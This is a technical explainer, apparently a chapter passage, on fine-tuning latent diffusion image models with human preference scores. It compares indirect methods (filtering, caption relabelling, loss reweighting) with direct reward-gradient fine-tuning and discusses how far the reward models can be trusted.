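# Direct and indirect fine-tuning of latent diffusion models with human feedback

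## Latent diffusion models, human preference scores, and the meaning of "direct" and "indirect"

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, is an image generator that starts from random noise in a compressed space, removes the noise step by step guided by a written prompt, and decodes the result into pixels. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. The resulting base model imitates these images, and people often dislike its output. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) list miscounted objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, unattractive styles and harmful content as the usual complaints. They attribute these problems to training images that are noisy and differ from what users ask for.

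Fine-tuning with human feedback is a second, far shorter round of training that moves the base model toward images people prefer. Most methods rely on a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score an image and its prompt. These methods differ in how they use the score to train the generator. In an indirect method, the score only selects, labels or weights training images, and the generator then trains on its usual loss. Direct reward fine-tuning passes the gradient of the score (how each pixel would have to change to raise the score) back through the generator to update its weights. Xu and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 and argued that the direct approach works better.

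### How the generator trains and samples

Diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 images took about five days on a newer chip. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that the eye does not notice, so Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder to compress images. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a small array of numbers, the latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds the image from the latent. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The autoencoder then stays fixed,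 and diffusion operates only on latents.

A training step takes one captioned image and encodes it. It picks a noise level $t$ and an array of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at random, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Its error, squared and averaged over images, noise levels and noise, is the denoising loss:

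$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0, c, \epsilon, t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which let every location in the latent use information from every word of the text. This loss does not measure how good the image is. Developers who want to steer the generator while keeping the loss can change the images, change the captions, or weight an image's error.

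Sampling runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise $z_T$ and removing it over many sequential steps. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and subtracting it gives a one-step guess at the finished latent, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. Because early guesses are poor, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner latent $z_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean lies between the current latent and the guess. It repeats this, typically a few dozen times, and decodes the last latent. The finished image therefore depends on the whole chain of steps, even though training handles one noise level at a time.

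Almost every sampler also uses classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade variety for quality. During training they replace the caption with an empty one at random, so that a single network can predict noise with or without a prompt. During sampling the network runs both ways at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), with a guidance scale $s \ge 1$:

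$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big).$$

At $s=1$ this is the plain conditional prediction; 7.5 is a common default for Stable Diffusion. A user can also replace the empty caption with a description of something unwanted, called a negative prompt, which pushes each step away from that description. One of the earliest indirect methods depends on negative prompts. It trains the generator to associate a phrase with bad images, then uses that phrase as the negative prompt.

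Guidance reduces diversity (see also the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026), but people accept this loss. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found that users usually preferred images generated at a guidance scale of 9 to those at a scale of 3. Yet high scales give a worse Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. When they compared nine models on ordinary photo captions, ranking by that distance correlated with human preference at −0.90. A generator can fit its training data better and please people less, which is a reason to fine-tune on preferences.

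Most recent image models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use flow matching. The mixture of latent and noise follows a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity along it, $\epsilon - z_0$. Sampling starts from noise and takes small steps backward along the predicted velocity, usually without adding new noise. The loss is still a squared error at one random noise level, so "denoising loss" covers both versions, and filtering or weighting works with either.

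### Why the probability of an image is out of reach

The standard way to tune a language model on human feedback raises the probability of answers that scored well. It can do so because a language model gives the probability of a whole answer: multiply the probability of each word-piece given those before it, all of which the network outputs anyway. A diffusion model has no such product for a finished image. Any image could have come from endlessly many chains of noisier latents, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

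$$p_\theta(z_0 \mid c) = \int p(z_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c)\; dz_1 \cdots dz_T.$$

With 40 steps and 16,384 numbers per latent, the integral runs over 655,360 dimensions. Nobody can compute it, and sampling chains at random does not help much, because almost none of them end at the image in question. There is a formula for the probability under the deterministic sampler, but evaluating it takes many passes through the network for every image, which is too slow for a training loop.

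Xu and colleagues write that methods from language models fail to carry over because the many-step process "cannot yield likelihoods" for its images. This is true of whole images, but it does not rule out reinforcement learning. Each factor in the product is a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so the probability of any single denoising step is easy to calculate. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes how policy-gradient methods treat each step as a separate decision and avoid the integral.

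Another option is to use the denoising loss in place of the missing probability. Ho and Salimans note that if training spreads the noise levels evenly on a particular scale (the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio), the loss is proportional to a bound on the log-probability of the data. Practical models weight the noise levels differently because this produces better images, so Rombach and colleagues call their loss a reweighted bound. A low denoising loss on an image therefore corresponds only roughly to a high probability of generating it. Methods that weight images by their reward rely on this approximation.

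### From human choices to a score

People are bad at giving images marks out of ten on a steady scale and better at saying which of two they prefer. Reward models therefore learn from comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every image $x$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$ and the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a choice:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

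A gap of 1 means that people pick the better image 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts a network $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with $x_w$ the winner and $x_l$ the loser of each pair:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x_w) - r_\phi(c,x_l)\big)\right].$$

This loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged. Comparing the score of a castle image with that of a cat image may therefore mean little, and a method that ranks images across prompts can select easy prompts instead of good images.

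Most of the early experiments used three scorers from 2023, which were trained on human choices gathered in different ways. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 users from a Discord channel where a bot answered each prompt with several images, usually four, and the user sent one back for refinement. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a prompt lies closer to the chosen image than to the rejected ones. The Human Preference Score (HPS) is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the prompt and the image in that space. The highest-scoring image was the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human judges and 26.1% for chance.

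For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data company and gave them written criteria. The annotators rated images for faithfulness to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. Two months of work produced 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. Xu and colleagues built the scorer on BLIP, another image-and-text network. The scorer overfitted quickly, and freezing 70% of its layers gave the best accuracy.

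Kirstain and colleagues built a web app instead. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, chose one or declared a tie, and received a new image in place of the rejected one. They trained their scorer, PickScore, on a version of the data with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. PickScore's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the target for a tie is an even split. Because the users wrote their own prompts, they knew what they wanted, which hired annotators can only guess. But some users kept at the same prompt for a long time. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34.9% of the examples have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times.

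### How far the scores can be trusted

ImageReward chose the same image as the human in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, compared with 54.8% for untuned CLIP and 50% for random guessing. That is about how well one annotator predicts another's choice. On a separate set of 778 pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers 71.2%. Some improvement is still possible, since the researchers agreed with the annotators' majority choice 73.4% of the time. A majority choice is easier to predict because it averages out individual differences in taste.

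Claims that a scorer beats humans need the same care. PickScore reached 70.5% on its own test set, against 68.0% for "expert" humans, but these experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the user had in mind. Random guessing scores 56.8% on that test because the scoring gives half a point when either the user's choice or the prediction is a tie.

Later scorers use larger networks and more training data. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons that include photographs and images from newer generators. Each pair had 9 to 19 annotators, except those taken from Midjourney users. The team replaced CLIP with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, and their network outputs a mean and a spread for each score so that doubtful labels do less harm. The table gives the accuracies they report on four test sets. It also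 includes the newest version, from *HPSv3++* (2026), and agreement among people where someone has measured it.

| Scorer | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| HPS (2023) | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
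| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| HPSv3++ (2026) | 66.0% | 70.5% | – | 86.7% |
| One person predicting another | 65.3% | 68.0% | 78.1% | – |

Accuracy on ImageReward's test set rose by less than two points in three years, which is consistent with disagreement among people setting the limit. The gain is large on HPDv3, which includes newer generators, and ImageReward's accuracy falls to 58.6% there. *HPSv3++* attributes such drops to training on older generators, which leads scorers to misjudge images from newer ones. The scorers also differ in what they measure. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward gives more weight to faithfulness to the prompt than PickScore does, and Kirstain and colleagues themselves noticed PickScore favoring the prettier image at the expense of the prompt. HPSv3 has a larger backbone, but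 *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that it is substantially worse at understanding images than the vision-language model it started from.

The averages also don't show where the errors occur. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed when comparing images from each pair of generators. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between the weak GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Fine-tuning mostly needs the harder kind of comparison, between images that one generator made for the same prompt.

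The data behind *HPSv3++* consist entirely of such pairs, and HPSv3 agrees with the human label on about three in four. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the curators had discarded every pair where both HPSv3 and a second automatic judge contradicted the human label, which cut the aesthetic comparisons from 164,000 to 117,000. If the test pairs are typical of the rest, HPSv3 agreed with only a little over half of the original human labels, though some of those labels were surely mistakes. Still, a score that ranks generators well can be close to guesswork when comparing images from a single generator, and a training method that responds strongly to small differences in score will fit a lot of noise.

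*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Bradley-Terry scorer on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators. It adds separate reward scores for requested content and unwanted additions, because the preference score does not explicitly measure whether an image follows the prompt.

### The objective that both approaches share

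Suppose the reward model is good enough to use. The obvious aim, the highest possible average reward, has a degenerate answer: for each prompt, draw the single top-scoring image every time, even if it is a freak that only the scorer likes. The usual objective therefore charges the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ for moving away from the base model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)\big].$$

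The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For any reward, the ideal solution has a closed form:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $r = \beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective. For each prompt it becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \Vert p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$, and only the first part depends on $\theta$. It reaches its maximum, zero, when $p_\theta = p^*$.

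The formula describes what a perfect method would do. If the base model draws two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal model draws the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so the worse image almost never appears. Two images with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model, however small $\beta$ is. Some loss of variety is therefore expected, but a model that drops one of two equally good kinds of image has departed from the ideal. An image that the base model could not draw remains impossible, since its probability starts at zero.

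Both approaches can in principle reach the ideal solution. Drawing images from the base model and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives a weighted sample from $p^*$, and a generator that fitted those weighted images perfectly would reach the optimum without using the gradient of the reward. Liu and colleagues point to the same result in reinforcement learning, where exponential weights approximately solve the penalised problem. The approaches differ in how close they get with finite data and computing, and individual methods differ in how closely they follow this objective. Many methods omit the KL term, and some of these stop training early or mix in ordinary training images instead. Methods that keep the term usually compute the penalty one denoising step at a time, because the divergence between finished images would require the same integral as before.

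### What "direct" means, and what it does not

Xu and colleagues divided fine-tuning methods into direct and indirect after ruling out two other approaches. They thought ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't work because they had no likelihoods to use. Classifier guidance, an older technique that steers sampling with the gradient of an image classifier, works only during sampling, and its classifier must learn from partly noisy latents, while people can judge only finished images. The remaining recent methods either filtered images with a reward model to get new training data or changed the loss coefficients by weighting each image according to its quality. Xu and colleagues call both "indirect" and object that they depend heavily on having the right fine-tuning data and improve the generator only mildly. They call their own algorithm, ReFL, "direct" because it sends the gradient of the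 score into the generator.

The difference shows in the update that a single image contributes. An indirect method changes the weights along

$$w(r)\;\nabla_\theta \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $w(r)$ is a number that depends on the reward. Filtering is the case where $w$ is 0 or 1, and relabelling leaves $w$ alone and alters the caption $c$. A direct method changes them along

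$$\nabla_\theta\, r(c,x_\theta) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta},$$

where $x_\theta$ is an image that the generator has just produced. In the first case the reward contributes one number per image. In the second it contributes a direction for every pixel, hundreds of thousands of numbers, which is the best argument for expecting faster progress from direct training. It is also a reason for worry, because those directions are only as sound as the scorer's reaction to tiny changes in an image, and nobody collected human judgements on those. The first approach accepts any score at all, including a person's yes or no. The second needs a differentiable one.

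Policy-gradient methods fit neither the "direct" nor the "indirect" label, because they update the generator on its own fresh images but use the reward only as a number. Liu and colleagues treat them as a separate family, alongside reward weighting and direct reward fine-tuning. The original contrast also combines two differences, how a method uses the reward and where its training images come from. ReFL scores images that the generator produces during training, while the filtering and weighting methods of early 2023 mostly trained on a set fixed in advance. A gap in results could come from either difference.

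"Direct" has a second, unrelated meaning in this field. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that came from language models, trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images. It is called direct because it doesn't use a separate reward model. Without a reward model, there is no reward gradient to backpropagate, so the method is not direct in Xu and colleagues' sense.

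## Changing the data: filtering and relabelling images

The least disruptive way to use a preference score is to change the training data and leave the training code alone. Users of image generators usually have to pick the one good image out of several. In March 2023, Wu and colleagues, who built the HPS scorer, argued from this that Stable Diffusion can already make images that people like but lacks "awareness" of what they dislike. If so, training it on images marked as good or bad should be enough to give it that awareness.

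### Teaching the generator what a bad image is

Their method starts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images that users of a Discord channel made with Stable Diffusion, together with the prompts. HPS scores every image, and each image competes only with others for the same prompt. If a prompt has $n$ images with scores $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the best one has a softmax share of

$$p = \frac{\exp(h_{\max})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(h_i)},$$

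and it enters the training set if $p > \alpha/n$. An even split would give every image $1/n$, so the setting they used, $\alpha = 2$, demands twice an even share. The same rule applied to the negated scores picks out the worst image.

If four images have scores of 21, 20, 19.5 and 19, the best has a share of 0.58, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so it is included. The worst image's share, computed on the negated scores, is only 0.47, so it is excluded. If the top score were 20.5 instead, both shares would be 0.46 and the prompt would contribute nothing. A prompt with only two images can never contribute, because its threshold is 1.

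The rule compares scores only within a prompt, so it cannot fill the training set with easy prompts. It also discards cases where the scores are close, because scorers are least reliable there.

Wu and colleagues then used the prompts as captions for the preferred images and put "Weird image." in front of the caption of each non-preferred image. Without that prefix, training on bad images would teach the generator to make more of them. This gave them 37,572 preferred and 21,108 non-preferred images. To keep the model from drifting, they added 200,231 real images from the web collection LAION-5B that an automatic aesthetic scorer had rated above 6.5, so more than three quarters of the training images were real. They trained for 10,000 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small low-rank matrices to them.

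At sampling time the phrase becomes the negative prompt, so every denoising step moves away from what the generator has learned to call weird.

For their user study, Wu and colleagues took 100 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated one image per prompt with each model, starting from the same noise. Five people chose the image that better matched the prompt writer's intention. The tuned model won the majority vote on 72% of the prompts and the original on 28%. The gain was largest where the original image had obvious defects. The tuned model could hardly improve the many original images that were already good, which fits the diagnosis that the method mainly removes failures.

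With 100 prompts the margin of error is about nine points, so the preference is real, but its cause is less certain. Wu and colleagues also trained a control on the real images alone. Their published samples show it still drawing unnatural limbs that the full method corrects, but they did not include the control in the vote. Attractive real images help by themselves. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,350 LAION images with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5, and its average ImageReward score rose from 0.02 to 0.32. Some of the 72% may therefore come from the real images and not from the HPS labels.

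Later work has continued to learn the bad side separately. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains a second set of weights on reversed preferences, either by swapping winner and loser in each pair or by flipping the reward. Guidance then pushes away from the prediction these weights make. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.20, and it also improved models already tuned by other methods. The two sets of weights have to stay similar because guidance magnifies the difference between their noise predictions. If the predictions were unrelated, a guidance scale of 7.5 would increase the variance of the noise almost a hundredfold. *Diffusion-NPO* therefore mixes part of the positive weights into the negative ones. *Self-NPO* (2025) obtains the negative model from the generator alone, without preference labels.

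### Writing the score into the caption

The "Weird image." prefix sorts images into two grades, while *HIVE* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses five. Its system edits an existing picture according to a written instruction. Annotators ranked several outputs for each of about 3,600 pairs of image and instruction, and a reward model trained on these rankings scored the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues then divided the set into fifths by reward and added a sentence to each instruction, from "The image quality is one out of five" up to five out of five. The generator trains on its usual denoising loss with the longer text, which they call the condition reward loss. When someone uses the system, the sentence added to the instruction is always the one for five out of five. Even the worst fifth of the data is useful for training, because the generator learns from it what a low grade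 means.

A label can stand in for a reward because of Bayes' rule. Suppose a person likes an image with probability proportional to $\exp(r(c,x))$. The images that the person likes then follow the distribution $p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\exp(r(c,x))$, up to a constant, which is exactly the ideal solution of the penalised objective for $\beta = 1$. For other values of $\beta$, the derivation in *HIVE* leads to

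$$p^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p(x\mid c, \text{liked})^{\,1/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance with a scale of $1/\beta$, which starts from the model without the label and moves past the model with it. If a generator has learned the labels, users could therefore adjust the strength of the preference after training by changing the guidance scale. The match is only rough, because guidance acts on each noise level separately.

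Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 instructions for 200 real images, with three raters each. It won about 25% more votes than the same model trained without human feedback, and about as many as a version that weighted the loss by the reward. The version that gave the generator a coarse label, one of five sentences, won 25.8% more votes than a version that gave it the raw score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the raw-score version's weaker result to overfitting when the model is asked for the highest score.

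### Generate, rank, train, repeat

Both methods train once, on a set that never changes. Dong, Xiong and colleagues turned selection into a loop in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate $K$ images for each with the current model.
2. Score the images and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept images with its ordinary loss, then go back to step 1.

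The loop ends when the reward levels off. Only the ranking of the images matters, so the scale of the scorer's numbers has no effect. Generating more images per prompt helps, but slowly. Dong and colleagues bound the best image's advantage over the average by a quantity that grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of images per prompt, so going from 8 images to 32 raises the bound by only 29%. Running more rounds is more effective because each one starts from a better generator.

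Suppose a generator gets some detail right in one image out of a thousand, and the scorer always ranks a correct image first. The best of eight images is then right 0.8% of the time. If fine-tuning on those best images reproduces that rate exactly, the rate for the best of eight rises to 6.2%, 40% and 98% over the next three rounds, but it stays at zero if the generator never gets the detail right to begin with.

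Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads if the model fits every round's selection perfectly. In their version, a person picks one of $K$ images with odds that follow the Bradley-Terry model. As $K$ grows, a round multiplies the probability of each image by $\exp(r)$, apart from normalisation, and after $t$ rounds

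$$p_t(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,\exp\big(t\,r(x)\big).$$

This is the ideal solution again, with $\beta = 1/t$. Stopping after fewer rounds therefore has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, keeping the model closer to where it began. This is convenient for image models because RAFT's optional KL term needs image probabilities that a diffusion model cannot provide.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if a model is retrained indefinitely on only the images users pick from its output, its average reward keeps rising, but it loses variety until it makes only the highest-scoring images that the first model could already make. If each round also includes real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution and its average reward still improves on the starting point. Their proof assumes that people's preferences don't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving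 Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences shift toward whatever people have been looking at. Training only on user-picked images then amplifies small initial advantages until one kind of image takes over, while a large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome. These results suggest that Wu and colleagues were right to include real images in their training set, although those images make their user study harder to interpret.

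Dong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on language models, and their main image experiment is narrow. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces poor images at 256 by 256 pixels, so they tried to restore quality at that size using ten one-word prompts, such as "cat" and "ship", and an automatic aesthetic scorer. The average aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14. Training took 8.4 minutes on one graphics processor, against 415 minutes for DDPO, a policy-gradient method that reached similar scores. The same scorer chose the training images and measured the improvement, so the experiment shows that the method can raise a score with little compute but provides little evidence about what people would prefer.

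### A few thousand images, chosen with care

The selected images can also come from sources other than the generator. For the image model Emu, a team at Meta started with a pool of billions of images (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *Emu*). Automatic filters, including one based on the number of likes, cut the pool to 200,000, and general annotators reduced it to 20,000. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then judged composition, lighting and colour, and whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. They kept 2,000, and people wrote a caption for each one. The last two rounds of filtering used human feedback directly, without a reward model.

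The base model had been trained on 1.1 billion images. Fine-tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, enough to show each fine-tuning image up to 480 times. Dai and colleagues stopped while the loss was still falling, because longer training on such a small set made the model worse at generating the wide range of images it could produce before.

Raters found the tuned model's image more appealing than the base model's on 82.9% of 1,600 standard test prompts and 91.2% of 2,100 prompts modelled on real use. Faithfulness to the prompt also improved, with raters favouring the tuned model on 36.7% of the standard prompts, the base model on 21.0%, and neither on the rest. Dai and colleagues suspect the handwritten captions helped.

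Their most informative experiment varied the size of the fine-tuning set. Before tuning, the model beat SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, on visual appeal in 24.8% of comparisons. It won 60.3% after tuning on 100 images and 67.0% after tuning on 2,000. A hundred images are too few to teach a model much about how the world looks, but they can teach it which of the things it already draws people want. This result is therefore better evidence for the "awareness" diagnosis than Wu and colleagues' own study.

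Meta did not release its 2,000 images. Startsev and colleagues built an open counterpart from about 10 billion web images, using a diffusion model to rate them. They scored 1,000 images by hand, then looked for the cross-attention activations, for words such as "aesthetic" and "complex", that best separated the good images from the bad. They summed these activations to rank the 300 million images that had passed cruder filters, and kept the top 3,350.

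They fine-tuned five Stable Diffusion models on this set. Raters preferred the tuned version's aesthetics in 57% to 69% of comparisons and its richness of detail in 67% to 81%. The match to the prompt barely changed. For the largest model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, raters preferred the tuned version on freedom from defects in only 41% of comparisons, perhaps because richer scenes have more places for defects to appear. Larger sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images, chosen with a looser threshold, gave worse aesthetics on all five models.

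These gains are much smaller than Emu's. Startsev and colleagues think the newer generators had already received some fine-tuning of this kind before release. If they are right, a developer can get most of the benefit only once.

### Choosing among human judgements

The same logic applies to the preference data themselves. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with 850,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. They train with direct preference optimization, so the loss is no longer the plain denoising loss, but the filter comes before it and doesn't depend on it. FiFA, as they call the filter, ranks each pair by

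$$f = \big|\,r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\,\big| + a\,q(c) + b\,\log d(c).$$

The first term is the gap between the reward scores of the two images. The second, $q(c)$, is a language model's rating of the prompt for clarity, suitable difficulty and harmlessness. The third uses the distance $d(c)$ from the prompt to a near neighbour among the other prompts, so it favours unusual prompts. The constants $a$ and $b$ were both 0.5.

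Yang and colleagues kept the 5,000 pairs that FiFA ranked highest. On 400 prompts, annotators preferred the SDXL model trained on these pairs 54.8% of the time and the one trained on all 850,000 pairs 37.0% of the time. Training on the smaller set took 18.3 GPU hours, compared with 1,760.4 for the full set. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on FiFA's selection worked better than training on 5,000 random pairs or on the pairs whose winners had the highest scores. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps between the two images' scores worked worst. In many of those pairs, the images differ only in style, and another annotator could easily have preferred the other image.

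A weakness of the formula is that it takes the absolute value of the gap, so a pair on which the scorer contradicts the person ranks as high as one on which they agree, even though either the scorer or the person must be wrong. Selecting by the gap alone also brought in worse prompts, with an average rating of 5.71 out of 10 compared with 6.81 for the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues generated images for three neutral prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Training on the full dataset increased harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt, whereas the model trained on FiFA's selection produced fewer than the untuned model. Rating the prompts therefore reduced harmful output, which the preference score does not measure.

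### What selection makes easy, and where it runs out

All these methods can run on ordinary fine-tuning code, though FiFA's pairs need a standard preference loss. Anything that ranks or rejects examples can be the judge, including a neural scorer, a count of likes, a language model's assessment of a prompt, or a photographer. Generation, scoring and training can happen at different times, so only one large network needs to be in memory at a time. A finished dataset can also be used to fine-tune many generators, as Startsev and colleagues showed with five.

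As Dong and colleagues point out, developers can also look through the selected images before training on them and notice when a scorer has started to reward the wrong thing. This works well for Emu's 2,000 pictures, but is less of a safeguard for *Fine-T2I* (2026), an open fine-tuning set with 6,145,693 synthetic images, where people can check only a sample. Selection remains part of current practice. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning first on a curated subset of images, then using several scorers together to decide the winner of each pair for preference training.

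The main limit of selection is that it can only use images that already exist. When those images come from the model being tuned, its best outputs limit how much it can improve. Zhang and colleagues report that human feedback did not help when every output of the untuned model had the same fault. Images from elsewhere can raise this limit. The synthetic images in *Fine-T2I* come from stronger generators than many of the models that might train on them, and Emu's images were not made by a generator. But a few thousand outside images will not fill large gaps in what a model has learned, and Dai and colleagues warn that Emu may still struggle with objects that were too rare in its pre-training data.

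Methods other than filtering can also fail when none of the images show what the prompt asks for. *DiffExp* (2025) describes a run in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on its own fresh images to raise the ImageReward score for a prompt that mentioned a bicycle. None of the images contained a bicycle, so the reward had none to reinforce, and training changed the style of the pictures without adding one.

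A filter also discards information about the images it keeps. In Wu and colleagues' method, an image with a softmax share of 0.51 has the same weight in the loss as one with a share of 0.95, while an image with a share of 0.49 has no weight.

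## Changing the loss: weighting images by their reward

Loss reweighting retains more of the reward score than filtering does, because it multiplies each image's denoising loss by a number that rises with the reward, so a slightly better image counts slightly more. Lee, Liu and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (February 2023), a month before Wu and colleagues taught the same family of models to recognise a "weird image".

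### From good and bad labels to a weighted loss

Lee and colleagues chose prompts for which anyone can tell whether an image matches. They combined 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds, which gave 2,774 prompts such as "Two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion generated 6 or 60 images for each prompt, 27,528 in total. Two labellers saw three images for the same prompt at a time and marked each one good or bad, or skipped it. They marked 70% of the images for colour prompts and 67% for background prompts as good, but only 34% for counting prompts.

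The reward model takes the CLIP embeddings of the image and the prompt and passes them through a small network whose output lies between 0 and 1. It learns by squared error to output 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones. Lee and colleagues added a second task, prompt classification, to get more out of the labels. For every good image, a script writes altered prompts, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog. The model must then pick out the original prompt $c$ among the $N$ candidates $c_1, \dots, c_N$, using its own rewards:

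$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(c,x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(r(c_j,x)/T)}, \qquad T = 2.$$

The reward model's loss adds 0.5 times the negative logarithm of this probability to the squared error. The extra term penalizes the model for scoring an image highly regardless of the prompt, and it improved accuracy on both familiar and new prompts. On new prompts, the finished model's scores matched raters' choices between two images about 80% of the time.

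The loss for the generator has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim \text{generated}}\big[-r(c,x)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim \text{pre-training}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

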